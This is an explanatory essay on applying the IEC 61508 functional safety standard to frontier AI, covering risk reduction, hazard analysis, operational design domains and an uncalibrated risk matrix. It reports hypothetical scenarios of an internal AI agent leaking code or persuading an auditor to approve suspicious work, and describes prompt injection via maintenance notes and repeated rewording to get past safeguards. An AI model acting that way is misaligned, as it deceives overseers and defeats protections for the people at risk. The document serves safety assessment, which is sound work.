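# Applying generic functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 to AI systems

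## What IEC 61508 is and how it reasons about risk

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people and the environment from dangerous equipment. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. For example, a sensor that detects rising pressure in a boiler and a controller that then closes a valve provide functional safety because they act when something goes wrong. A thick steel wall around the boiler also makes it safer, but this is not functional safety because the wall does not have to act. The standard is generic, so engineers can apply the same method to a refinery, a railway or a medical device.

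Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. People look to IEC 61508 for guidance on these models because it has a worked-out method for deciding how much protection a dangerous technology needs, and because IEC meant it to serve fields that have no safety standard of their own.

### Origins, editions and parts

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of industrial shutdown systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems, as Lundteigen recounts in *Functional Safety* (2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Software was harder to inspect than hard-wired relays. A fault could stay hidden for a long time, until an unusual operating condition triggered it, and a quick change to the program could introduce a new one.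 National bodies reacted first. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) mentions guidelines from the British Health and Safety Executive and a German draft standard of 1990. By 1995 there was an international draft, numbered IEC 1508. Brazendale (1995) described it as a framework for later sector standards, and work on a version for process control had just begun.

The first edition of IEC 61508 dates from 1998, although IEC (2000) issued its hardware part only in May 2000. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, traces the standard to the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, but stresses that its writers always meant other industries to adapt it. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, reports a concern that process plants shaped the text far more than other applications, such as cars.

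The second edition (IEC, 2010) is still current at the end of 2026. The committee draft of the third edition went out for comment in October 2022, and Ladkin (2022) predicted that some of the new material would make people "very unhappy". A voting draft followed in February 2025. According to IEC project data, the software part reached its final text in June 2026 and voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, though IEC still lists Part 1 as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members work on the revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

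The main novelty for AI is a scope clause in the voting draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The clause sorts AI software into three "technology classes". The draft covers class I outright and class II in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note about the hardware that runs such software.

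The standard has seven parts, not all of which are binding. Normative text sets out what a user must do to claim compliance. Informative text gives examples and guidance, and a user may substitute another suitable method.

| Part | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General requirements for each phase of a system's life | Normative |
| 2 | Hardware, and its integration with software | Normative |
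| 3 | Software development | Normative |
| 4 | Definitions | Normative |
| 5 | Example methods for choosing safety integrity levels | Informative |
| 6 | Guidelines for applying Parts 2 and 3 | Informative |
| 7 | Overview of techniques and measures | Informative |

### The risk-reduction model

An example from Lundteigen's chapter illustrates this reasoning. A tank separates gas from liquid, and its contents could explode if they escaped into the air. An automatic controller regulates the tank through valves. If the outlet valve closes when it should not, pressure builds up and the tank may burst. To prevent this, an electronic shutdown system measures the pressure and closes the inlet valve when the reading is too high, and a purely mechanical relief valve releases gas to a flare.

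The tank is the equipment under control (EUC), the hazardous equipment or activity that the protective systems guard. The controller that runs it from day to day is the EUC control system. The explosive contents under pressure are a hazard (a potential source of harm), and overpressure is a hazardous event (an event that can cause harm). Ladkin found no guidance in the standard on how close to the injury an event must be to count as a hazardous event, and observed that most engineers he knew used the term for an accident or its direct precursor. The shutdown is a safety function, an action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there.

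Risk, in the standard, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The calculation for the tank holds severity fixed and works on frequency alone, in four steps:

1. The unprotected risk, which the standard calls "EUC risk", is the risk before anybody counts the safeguards. Lundteigen assumes that the outlet valve closes wrongly once a year, so the tank would overpressure once a year.
2. The tolerable risk is the level that people accept in the given context. The example puts it at one overpressure in 1,000 years.
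3. The necessary risk reduction is the gap between the two, here a factor of 1,000.
4. The residual risk is what remains with the safeguards in place. If the shutdown fails on one demand in 100 and the relief valve on one in 10, overpressure occurs 1 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 times a year.

The result meets the target exactly, with no margin for poor data. It also depends on the two safeguards failing independently. If one cause, such as frozen pipework, disabled the relief valve every time the shutdown failed, the combined reduction would be a factor of 100, and the tank would overpressure ten times as often as the target allows.

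A company can claim only limited reliability for an ordinary control system. If it assumes that a control function fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years), Part 1 requires it to treat the control system as a safety system and meet all the requirements that follow. A controller that causes one dangerous valve closure a year fails far too often for this rule to apply. The rule stops a company from understating the unprotected risk by claiming that its ordinary controls are extremely reliable.

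Reliability is only half of the matter. Fowler splits the risk reduction that a safety function delivers into three terms:

actual reduction = maximum reduction − loss from failures to act − new risk from wrong actions

The maximum is what the function would achieve if it never failed, and it depends on what the function does and how well. A shutdown valve that takes ten seconds to close is no help against a surge that bursts the tank in five, however reliable the valve is. The last term covers a function that acts at the wrong time or in the wrong way, such as when the inlet valve slams shut during normal running and sends a pressure wave up the pipe. Fowler concludes that an analysis of failures alone cannot establish whether a system is tolerably safe. Analysts first have to compare the unprotected risk with what the safeguards could achieve if they worked perfectly. He had earlier found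 that some safety practices in European rail and air traffic management neglected this comparison and concentrated on reliability.

His clearest example is from road traffic. In 2021 a British transport secretary promoted self-driving cars by citing the figure that 85% of road accidents involve human error. Fowler calls the inference a non sequitur. Accident statistics record only what drivers failed to prevent (1,752 deaths in Britain in the year to June 2019) and leave out the many collisions that drivers avoided. An automated car has to avoid those collisions too, or accidents could rise steeply even without human error.

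Tolerable risk is the weakest definition in the chain. The standard ties it to the "current values of society" without further explanation. Ladkin asked whether it is lawmakers, politicians or the people exposed who accept the risk. He tried the definition on German roads, where more than 5,000 people a year were dying at the time, roughly one inhabitant in 15,000. People went on driving, so in some sense they accepted the risk, and since the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, German roads would count as safe. By the same reasoning, every other country's roads would be safe whatever the death toll, and police campaigns against dangerous driving would go against the values of society. Ladkin still thought the basic idea was clear enough, that the limit has to come from society and no engineering theory can supply it.

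### The first five phases of the lifecycle

IEC 61508 divides all safety work into 16 lifecycle phases, from the first idea to decommissioning. The first five phases turn a description of the equipment into requirements for its safeguards.

In the concept phase, the team collects what it needs to know about the equipment, its control system and its surroundings, including the legal ones. It must also decide what counts as the equipment under control (EUC). For a pedestrian crossing, Fowler chooses the flow of traffic as the EUC and treats the pedestrians as part of the environment, because the cars endanger the people. Lundteigen warns against drawing the boundary too narrowly, since an analysis of a ship's propeller without its engine would miss dangers that arise from the interaction between the two. The safeguards stay outside the boundary because nobody yet knows which ones the equipment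 needs.

**Overall scope definition.** The team now sets the limits of the analysis. It might include every pipe that enters the tank and exclude the neighbouring building. Under the standard, the team should expect some iteration between this phase and the next.

In the **hazard and risk analysis**, the team identifies the hazardous events, works out what leads to them, and estimates their risk or at least their consequences. It must consider all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and deliberate attack. Process engineers often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which specialists go through the plant section by section and combine properties such as flow or pressure with guidewords such as "no", "more" or "reverse". At the tank, considering "more pressure" leads them to the closed outlet valve and then to the explosion. At this stage, the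 team is still studying the equipment and its controls. Fowler regrets that parts of the transport sector begin instead with the failures of the safety system.

**Overall safety requirements.** The team defines an overall safety function for each hazardous event and states what it must do and how much it must achieve. For the tank, the function could be to "keep the pressure below the design limit", which leaves open whether a valve closes or gas escapes to the flare. The team can state how much the function must achieve as the necessary risk reduction, the factor of 1,000 above, or as a tolerable rate for the hazardous event, which it can derive without knowing the unprotected risk. Suppose that one overpressure in ten kills somebody and that society tolerates one such death in 10,000 years. Overpressure may then happen once in 1,000 years. Fowler considers using a tolerable rate more practical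 for transport, where the unprotected risk is hard to estimate, and the same would hold for any technology that nobody has observed without its safeguards. However, the team must then know how often the event leads to harm.

**Overall safety requirements allocation.** The team divides the required risk reduction among particular safeguards. In the example, the shutdown system must reduce risk by a factor of 100 and the relief valve by a factor of 10. The team then assigns the shutdown system a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability. The relief valve gets no SIL because it contains no electronics. The standard's advice on this phase amounts to using appropriate techniques for combining probabilities, which Fowler finds "less than helpful". Nobody has chosen the technology yet, so nobody can show that two safeguards will fail independently. He therefore treats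 any result as tentative until the detailed design exists.

The other eleven phases cover planning, design, installation, validation, operation, modification and disposal.

### What the standard prescribes and what it leaves to its users

All five phases are normative. A company that claims compliance must analyse its hazards and specify safety functions that reduce the risk to a tolerable level, but the standard does not define that level. According to a note in the introduction to IEC's voting draft, the document sets no integrity level for any safety function and does not mandate a method for determining one.

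The methods in Part 5, including its well-known example risk matrix, do not fill the gap. IEC (2010) describes them as simplified illustrations of general principles, not a definitive account, and refers anyone who wants to apply them to the original sources. Which method is suitable depends on the sector and the circumstances. The new edition will hardly change this, since the only significant changes IEC lists for Part 5 are updated references and alignment with the other parts.

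The binding numbers in the standard include the failure rates for each integrity level and the threshold of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for control systems. The standard also limits what anyone may claim for a single safety system. For a system that rarely has to act, the claim can be no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. All of these numbers concern the reliability of equipment, and none of them sets how much harm is acceptable. If an operator declared one tank overpressure in ten years tolerable, the required risk reduction would be only 10, which the relief valve alone would provide. The calculation would be correct. One could object that society doesn't accept that risk, but the standard contains no test that would settle the argument. Lundteigen notes that authorities, companies or society set the acceptance criteria, depending on the sector, and that the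 task is uncomfortable because any threshold implies that some deaths are acceptable.

The omission is deliberate and follows from the standard's two purposes. The first is to serve as a base for sector standards, in which a committee that knows one industry adapts the generic rules to it. IEC 61511, for example, does this for process plants. Where a sector standard exists, it takes precedence. The scope clause of the voting draft leaves the choice of integrity levels to people with detailed knowledge of the application, which a generic committee cannot have for every industry.

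The second purpose of IEC 61508 is direct use where no sector standard exists. Manufacturers also apply it directly to products they sell to several industries. Independent companies certify these products, because IEC issues no certificates. A certified pressure sensor does not need its own figure for tolerable risk, because the plant that buys it will have one. Someone who applies IEC 61508 to a whole hazardous activity in a field without a sector standard gets the lifecycle, the definitions and the reliability bands, but has to determine and justify the tolerable risk without further help.

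## Defining the equipment, its use and its hazards when the system is a general-purpose model

The safety lifecycle begins by defining the equipment under control and its hazards, so anyone applying it to AI must first determine the AI's role. A language model might be the source of danger to people or part of the system that protects them. It might also have no connection to the plant, if an engineer only uses it to write the program for a shutdown controller.

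### Three roles for AI

Technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) treats these as separate uses of AI, which it also grades by usage level. The draft that follows it, TS 22440-1, keeps the division almost unchanged, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The series is still unfinished, and the comment period on its third part, a set of worked examples, closed in April 2026.

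When AI is the hazardous equipment or its controller, safety functions that don't use AI protect against its failures. A relief valve opens at the same pressure regardless of what raised it, so the plant can be acceptably safe even if the AI is fairly unreliable. Using AI inside a safety function is more demanding, because an AI error can be a failure of the protection itself, as when a neural network that should stop a robot arm fails to detect a person nearby. When AI is a tool for designing or checking safety functions, it causes harm indirectly, through a mistake that an engineer fails to notice.

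One project can use AI in several roles. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a robot safety system that relies on AI perception and whose written safety rules were turned into formal logic with the help of a language model. The paper does not claim full certification. Using a model as a tool has its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a language-model tool that performs hazard analyses and finds that it could leave a model call unlogged, attribute two documents to different model versions without alerting anyone, or email a report that still contained errors.

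The distinction between controller and safety function also depends on the application. Lundteigen notes that control functions fall within functional safety when safety depends on their continuous operation, as in railway signalling. An AI system that drives a car is both controller and safety function, because it continuously keeps the car away from pedestrians. The plant agent described below is easier to classify.

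### One plant and the whole public

Two cases show how much depends on the setting. All the figures in them are invented for illustration.

In case A, a language-model agent (a model that acts through software tools) changes setpoints in one chemical plant. A setpoint is a target value, such as a temperature, which an ordinary controller then maintains. Without protection, the agent causes a dangerous overpressure once in 20 years, and one such event in ten kills someone:

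1/20 × 1/10 = 0.005 fatal accidents per year, or one in 200 years

In case B, the developer releases the same model to the public. People use it for whatever they like, and the hazards include deliberate misuse. Case B has no figure because it is unclear what to count.

The 20 years in case A refer to overpressures, not to mistakes by the agent. Once in 20 years is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. As a failure rate for the agent, this would be below the minimum of 10⁻⁵ per hour that Part 1 sets for ordinary control systems. But if the agent picks a dangerous setpoint every two years, and one time in ten the plant is in a state where this leads to overpressure, the overpressure rate is the same. The agent's own failure rate is then well above the minimum, so it can remain an ordinary control system. The operator must still meet the conditions that Omron (2025), an automation supplier, lists in a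 customer guide: demonstrate the assumed failure rate, identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep the control system separate from the safety system. Identifying those failure modes is very hard for a model that can output any text.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a research counterpart to Case A, in which agents help a process plant recover from faults. The model proposes a new setpoint within fixed bounds. A validator then tests the change on a simulation of the plant, because a permissible value can still be physically unreachable, for example when the cooling already runs at full power. If the validator rejects the proposal, the model receives the reason and tries again, and after a fixed number of attempts an engineered fallback takes over. The model never has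 authority to act alone, and the plant's interlocks (rules in the control system that block unsafe operations) remain in place. Engineers must rebuild the knowledge base for every plant, which Vyas and colleagues consider the largest cost of deployment.

With such a design, the operator must decide whether the validator falls inside the boundary of the control system or is a separate safeguard. In case A, if it is part of the control system, the rate of one overpressure in 20 years already includes its benefit. If it is a safeguard, the unprotected rate must be the higher rate expected without it. Either choice is defensible, but the operator cannot count the validator's benefit twice.

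The plant also determines which commands are dangerous. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, asked four language models whether to allow commands to industrial machines. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when nobody is interrupting the light beam in front of the machine and unsafe when somebody is. The test used 15 pairs of cases like this, each with the same command but different machine states that required opposite answers. Given only the command, none of the models could reliably distinguish the two states, even with the safety rules in the prompt. When the prompt included the state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right.

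These were small models, and the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, so the scores are weak evidence about frontier AI. The limit on judging from text alone, however, applies to any model, however capable. If two situations are described in the same words but need different answers, a model that answers consistently must be wrong in one of them. In case A the operator can find out which measurements are missing and supply them, but a public chat service asked about mixing two chemicals has no sensor in the user's kitchen.

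| What the analyst must state | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The reactor, its ordinary controls and the agent | The model, the service around it, or the service and its users |
| Users | Trained staff in one control room | Anyone, including other companies' software and people who intend harm |
| Environment | Known substances, interlocks and operating limits | Whatever surrounds each user |
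| Demand rate on the safeguards | One overpressure in 20 years | Different for every use, and changing with the number and habits of users |
| Affected population | Staff and neighbours, whom the operator can count | Users, third parties and possibly whole societies |

The boundary of the equipment is harder to draw in case B than the table suggests. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model itself, so it resembles the thick wall of a boiler more than a shutdown valve. A developer who defines the model as the equipment and its content filters as the safeguards can therefore choose whether the unprotected risk is that of the released model without filters or that of an earlier version without refusal training. The two could differ enormously.

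General tests of the model do not fill the empty column. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) criticised current evaluations for concentrating on the model and giving too little attention to system designs, use cases and users. It added that fairly simple measures can improve a model's performance without expensive retraining, so a risk assessment may go out of date while the model stays the same. Scores obtained without context can also reflect the mix of test cases, as a small example from the experiment by Taukoor and colleagues shows. Given only the commands, one model allowed everything and scored 34%, while another denied everything and scored 66%, because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe. The opposite mix would have reversed the ranking.

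### Khlaaf's operational design domain

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without first stating where and how it will operate. The report dates from March 2023, although arXiv posted it only in June 2026. Its examples include GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, but the argument still applies to newer models because it depends on how many uses a model has, not on how capable it is.

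Khlaaf uses the engineering definition of safety, which is preventing a system from harming its surroundings. Because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm, she objects to equating safety with value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match human values. She classes alignment as an ordinary system requirement. In her example of a self-driving car, one system requirement is that the car should move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Writing the safety requirement depends on knowing that there are other road users and how they move.

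Road engineers use an operational design domain to state the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. General-purpose models have no such description. Khlaaf calls evaluating their risk "intractable" because they have too many applications, and therefore too many risks. The lack of a stated domain also means that nobody can tell when a model is operating outside the conditions it was built for.

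She proposes to describe the domain of an AI system in five categories:

- application or domain, with 17 sample entries that range from conservation to law
- users and agents, including data labellers, the people whose data the model learned from, and nine possible roles for a "human in the loop"
- vector, the part of the system through which harm arises or spreads, such as training data, source code or the user interface
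- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
- assets, such as computing power, data, money and staff.

Assessors choose an application, go through all the categories and ask which hazards arise from their combinations. Khlaaf's sample entries include a skin-cancer classifier that misses tumours because its training data underrepresented people who are not white, a self-driving car that accelerates out of control after a calculation error produces an invalid speed limit, and a data labeller who suffers lasting distress from hateful material. Khlaaf rates each hazard by severity and likelihood but does not say how to determine likelihood. A model meant for several domains needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

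Khlaaf cites aviation as a precedent. Under US rules (14 CFR part 21), the regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no certificate for a generic vehicle that might fly, sail or drive. She finds it unproductive, and contrary to established practice, to presume that assessors must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

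The precedent fits case A well. The operator can in effect certify one agent for one plant, and a second plant would need a second assessment. Case B is harder because a domain has to be enforceable. Pilot licences, inspections and air traffic control keep aircraft within their approved limits, while a chat service has only its terms of use and filters that may miss some prohibited uses. IEC 61508 also requires the team to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the analysis would still have to include patients even if the terms excluded medical advice.

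The taxonomy is also looser than the idea it borrows from. A car can measure rain and recognise a motorway, but a model could not detect the boundary of "human health". Protected characteristics and assets mostly describe who or what might be harmed, rather than the conditions of operation. Khlaaf asks users to refine the categories for their own field, but as they stand, they work better as a checklist for finding hazards than as a boundary. Even the checklist depends on choosing an application first. The sample lists contain 17 applications and 19 protected characteristics, which makes 323 pairs before counting users or vectors. An assessment of a public chatbot would have to cover all 323, while an assessment of the plant agent, which has one application, would have to cover only 19.

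### Drawing the boundary around the company

Another approach to a general-purpose model is to analyse the organisation that runs it. Khlaaf recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a complement to conventional hazard analysis. STPA, which grew out of Nancy Leveson's accident research, looks for unsafe interactions and inadequate control, which can cause an accident even when every component works. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a frontier AI company.

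The scenario came from an existing sketch of a safety argument. A company uses a capable agent for its internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, which might leak confidential code. Mylius followed the four stages of the method:

1. Define the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system boundary. The boundary enclosed the whole company, with its developers, human auditors, monitoring models and file stores, and left the internet outside.
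2. Map who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if it never comes, if it comes but is wrong, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.
4. Work out why each of these unsafe commands might occur.

Mylius listed six possible losses but analysed only one, through one of 18 hazards and four unsafe commands. In one of the resulting scenarios, staff notice a leak but delay the shutdown because managers want the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades an auditor to approve suspicious work. In a third, a software bug prevents the agent's memory from being reset, and nothing in the system checks whether the reset worked. Only the third scenario is purely technical, and testing the model alone would not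 have revealed the first.

Mylius concludes that STPA can uncover causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but does not claim that other systematic methods would miss them. This is a fair reading of limited evidence, since the analysis covered one hypothetical deployment and the sketch it improved on was not meant to be exhaustive. Some evidence from practice suggests that the effort can be worthwhile. In a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

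The study has two limitations for a user of IEC 61508. Its hazards come from a threat model that was assumed to exist already, so it explains how a known danger could come about but does not identify which dangers a general-purpose model poses. It also gives no frequencies, although the lifecycle needs some estimate of risk to compare with the tolerable level. Mylius answers that expert judgement may be the best available method where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe.

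The study supports Khlaaf's argument more than it challenges it. Mylius could draw the control structure because the deployment was specific, with one company, one kind of task and a known set of staff and software. That deployment is much closer to case A than to case B. Widening the boundary of the analysis catches management failures that a narrow analysis would miss, but somebody still has to specify what the model is for.

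### The York view

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety researchers at the University of York, agree with Khlaaf about context but see more value in work on the model itself. Their paper, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, defines "downstream" safety as assessing a system where it is used. A humanoid robot, for example, poses different risks in a care home, where it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, than in a factory, where it mainly endangers maintenance staff. "Upstream" safety covers what AI developers do before anyone knows how a model will be used, such as testing whether it can help to build weapons or evade human control.

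Engineers have tried to assess components before knowing their use. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report from their own experience that this kind of assessment is difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle, or several other arrangements. Covering them all took more work than analysing an actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

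McDermid and colleagues therefore want downstream analysts to work from the results of upstream tests. Suppose tests show a model to be vulnerable to distributional shift, meaning it performs worse when conditions differ from its training data. This is a general failure mode, not yet a hazard. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, analysts could turn it into specific questions, such as whether the road signs differ and whether the car still recognises them from far enough away. McDermid and colleagues call this approach speculative. They also think there are too many applications to analyse by hand, so the analysis would need to be automated.

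Dangerous capabilities form a separate category. The York researchers compare them to what aviation calls "particular risks", single failures with far-reaching effects, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. A dangerous capability deserves attention in every application, although the amount of harm depends on where the model is used and who uses it.

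*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds these ideas into a template for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level of the template is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The next level is an argument about the complete system, which in case A would cover the reactor, the operators and the interlocks. The system argument depends on arguments about the AI models inside the system, with one module for purpose-specific models and another for general-purpose models. In case A, the developer's tests would go in the general-purpose module. If the agent looked things up in the plant's documents, the argument for relying on this would go in the purpose-specific module.

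An example from intensive care shows how knowing the context of use can help engineers identify, measure and reduce a hazard. A model learned to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis. Clinicians knew that abrupt changes in the dose of a vasopressor could cause dangerous changes in blood pressure or heart rhythm. The team found that the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians. After the team changed the training to penalise large changes, the model's figure fell to 8% on the same cases.

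That model had a single purpose. For general-purpose models, the template relies on capability tests, outside audits and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that research on safety arguments based on such evidence is at an early stage. They argue that developers should first make sure that a model does not hide its behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, and then assess the safety risk once the context is known. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) also proposes evaluating the model in general first and then in the specific application.

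The York researchers and Khlaaf differ less than their emphasis suggests, since neither would put a risk figure on a model without a use. The York approach gives the operator in case A a place for the developer's test results, but in case B the system argument still lacks an operating environment. McDermid and colleagues suggest dividing the work among regulators. A maritime agency, for example, would deal with models that plan voyages, while a national AI regulator would deal with direct public use and risks that cut across sectors. This would remove many specific uses from case B but leave general public access, and with it most of the opportunities for misuse.

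### Misuse as a hazard

The hazard analysis in IEC 61508 has to cover deliberate attack. According to the book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, if an attack is reasonably foreseeable, the team should analyse the security threats and then the system's vulnerabilities. The standard doesn't require any specific protective action, but refers readers to IEC 62443, a separate series on industrial security.

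According to the same chapter, an intruder can upset a safety analysis by creating a hazard, making an existing one more frequent, or disabling the safety function that should deal with it. All three apply to case A. Vyas and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a maintenance note. A hidden instruction could raise the pressure every week, and the figure of one overpressure in 20 years would no longer hold.

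Disabling a safeguard undermines the risk calculation more seriously. The risk reduction factor of 100 credited to the tank's shutdown system holds only if demands on the system occur independently of whether it is working. An attacker can wait until the system is out of service or disable it first. Two safeguards also will not fail independently when an attacker has reason to defeat both.

In Case B, nobody needs to break in to cause harm. A customer can ask the public model to help with a fraud, and the harm falls on a third party. A threat analysis that looks for intruders could miss this. Khlaaf separates safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings, and proposes treating threats as one type of hazard within a wider safety assessment. Mylius takes a similar approach and avoids the word "accident" so that the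 analysis also covers deliberate misuse. According to BSI, the British standards body, the planned TS 22440 series will include general considerations on how security threats affect the safety of an AI system. That wording covers attacks on the system more clearly than harm done by using it.

Even once misuse is listed as a hazard, its likelihood is hard to estimate, because people, unlike valves, try again after a failed attempt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with something harmful, and that its safeguards let 1% of such requests through. If everyone asks once, about ten succeed. If everyone rewords the request and tries 100 times, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the share who succeed at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That is roughly 630 people, even though the safeguards still block 99% of requests. If one of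 them publishes a wording that works, the rest can copy it, and the safeguards will fail almost every time until the developer repairs them.

Security analysts estimate the risk of deliberate acts, usually by asking separately who might attack and how vulnerable the target is. Habli and colleagues point out that a model which explains a biological threat cannot cause the harm by itself, since someone must want to use the knowledge and have the means to do so. An estimate for a public model would need to cover how many people intend harm, how persistent they are, and what other resources they have. The developer can measure how often its safeguards fail in tests, but knows much less about these people. McDermid and colleagues noted that attempts to get around the safeguards of the models they discussed succeeded in tens of percent of cases, whereas conventional safety targets can be as strict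 as one failure in a million operations. They concluded that whether this is really so far from acceptable depends on the context of use.

McDermid and colleagues also hint at what a developer could count in case B. They suggest that the incidents Google DeepMind had written of keeping below a set level could be occasions when a safeguard is triggered. Limiting incidents would seem an odd aim if a single one might be a catastrophe, but with several safeguards in a row, a limit on how often one is triggered could still keep the risk acceptable. For a public model, the nearest equivalent to the demand rate of a shutdown valve would be the number of blocked requests, although this would leave out every harmful request that the filters did not detect.

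## The example risk matrix and why it cannot be used uncalibrated

Without protection, the plant agent in case A causes 0.005 fatal accidents a year, or one every 200 years. The operator must decide whether that is tolerable, and Part 5 of IEC 61508 contains a risk matrix that appears to answer this question. An analyst picks a row for how often an accident happens and a column for how severe it is, then reads the risk class where they meet.

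### The table and its note

IEC included this version in the final draft of the first edition, dated December 1997, as Table B.1. In the 2010 edition, IEC renumbered it C.1 and added "Example of" to the start of its title.

| Frequency | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | II | I | I | I |
| Probable | III | II | I | I |
| Occasional | III | III | II | I |
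| Remote | IV | III | III | II |
| Improbable | IV | IV | III | III |
| Incredible | IV | IV | IV | IV |

The classes run diagonally because severe accidents must be rarer to be tolerable. Class I includes catastrophic accidents that are at least "occasional", critical accidents that are at least "probable", and marginal accidents only if they are "frequent". IEC describes class I risks as intolerable and class IV risks as negligible. Risks in classes II and III can be tolerable, depending on the cost of reducing them further.

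The classes apply to the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Part 5 also uses the table earlier, to check whether the equipment needs safeguards. If the unprotected risk falls into class I, the operator has to reduce it. A class II risk needs further investigation, and class III and IV risks are tolerable.

According to the note under the table, the risk class in each cell depends on the sector and on the actual frequencies that words such as "frequent" stand for. IEC offers the table as an example of how to fill one in, "rather than as a specification for future use". In the surrounding text, IEC expects each industry, or group of comparable industries, to develop its own table, taking social, political and economic factors into account. Regulators, companies and the people exposed to the risk would agree on how often each kind of accident can be tolerated.

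### Case A in the table

If the accident in case A counts as catastrophic, its risk class depends on which word the operator chooses for a frequency of 0.005 a year. "Occasional" puts the agent's unprotected risk in class I (intolerable), "remote" in class II (doubtful) and "improbable" in class III (tolerable), although nothing at the plant has changed.

IEC gives one hint about the numbers, which is that "frequent" could mean more than ten times a year. The lenient scale in the next table starts from that figure and assumes that each band is ten times rarer than the one above it. The strict scale often appears with the IEC matrix, but the 1997 draft does not contain it.

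| Frequency | Lenient scale (accidents a year) | Strict scale (accidents a year) | Class if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | over 10 | over 10⁻³ | I |
| Probable | 1 to 10 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | I |
| Occasional | 0.1 to 1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | I |
| Remote | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | II |
| Improbable | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | III |
| Incredible | under 0.001 | under 10⁻⁷ | IV |

On the lenient scale, a rate of 0.005 a year is "improbable" and falls into class III, so the operator could run the agent without any further safeguard. On the strict scale, it is "frequent" and falls into class I. To reach class III there, the operator would have to cut the rate by a factor of 5,000, to below one in a million years.

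Calibration means fixing the numbers, units and populations behind the categories so that the results match an agreed tolerable risk. The example is uncalibrated in this sense. Both scales have numbers, which differ by a factor of 10,000, but nobody has shown that the boundary between their classes corresponds to a risk that the people concerned have accepted.

The severity words are just as open to interpretation. IEC suggests that "critical" could mean a single death or several severe injuries, which presumably leaves "catastrophic" for accidents that kill more than one person. If the overpressure in case A kills one operator, it belongs in the "critical" column, where "occasional" gives class II instead of class I. "Catastrophic" also has no upper limit, so an explosion that kills three people would share a column with a disaster that kills three million.

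The table also doesn't specify whether to count accidents at one plant or across all plants using the same system. The figure of 0.005 fatal accidents a year is for one plant. If 1,000 plants install the same agent, the expected total is five a year. On the lenient scale, that total is "probable" and falls in class I, although each plant on its own remains in class III.

Both results can be correct, because they concern different people. Suppose that each plant has 100 people at risk and that each accident kills one of them. A worker's chance of dying in such an accident is then 1 in 20,000 a year, whether or not the other 999 plants use the agent. The developer who sold the agent, or a national regulator, is responsible for all 1,000 plants, and so for five deaths a year. A usable table has to specify whether its limits apply to one person, one site or the whole public, and it may need separate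 limits for each.

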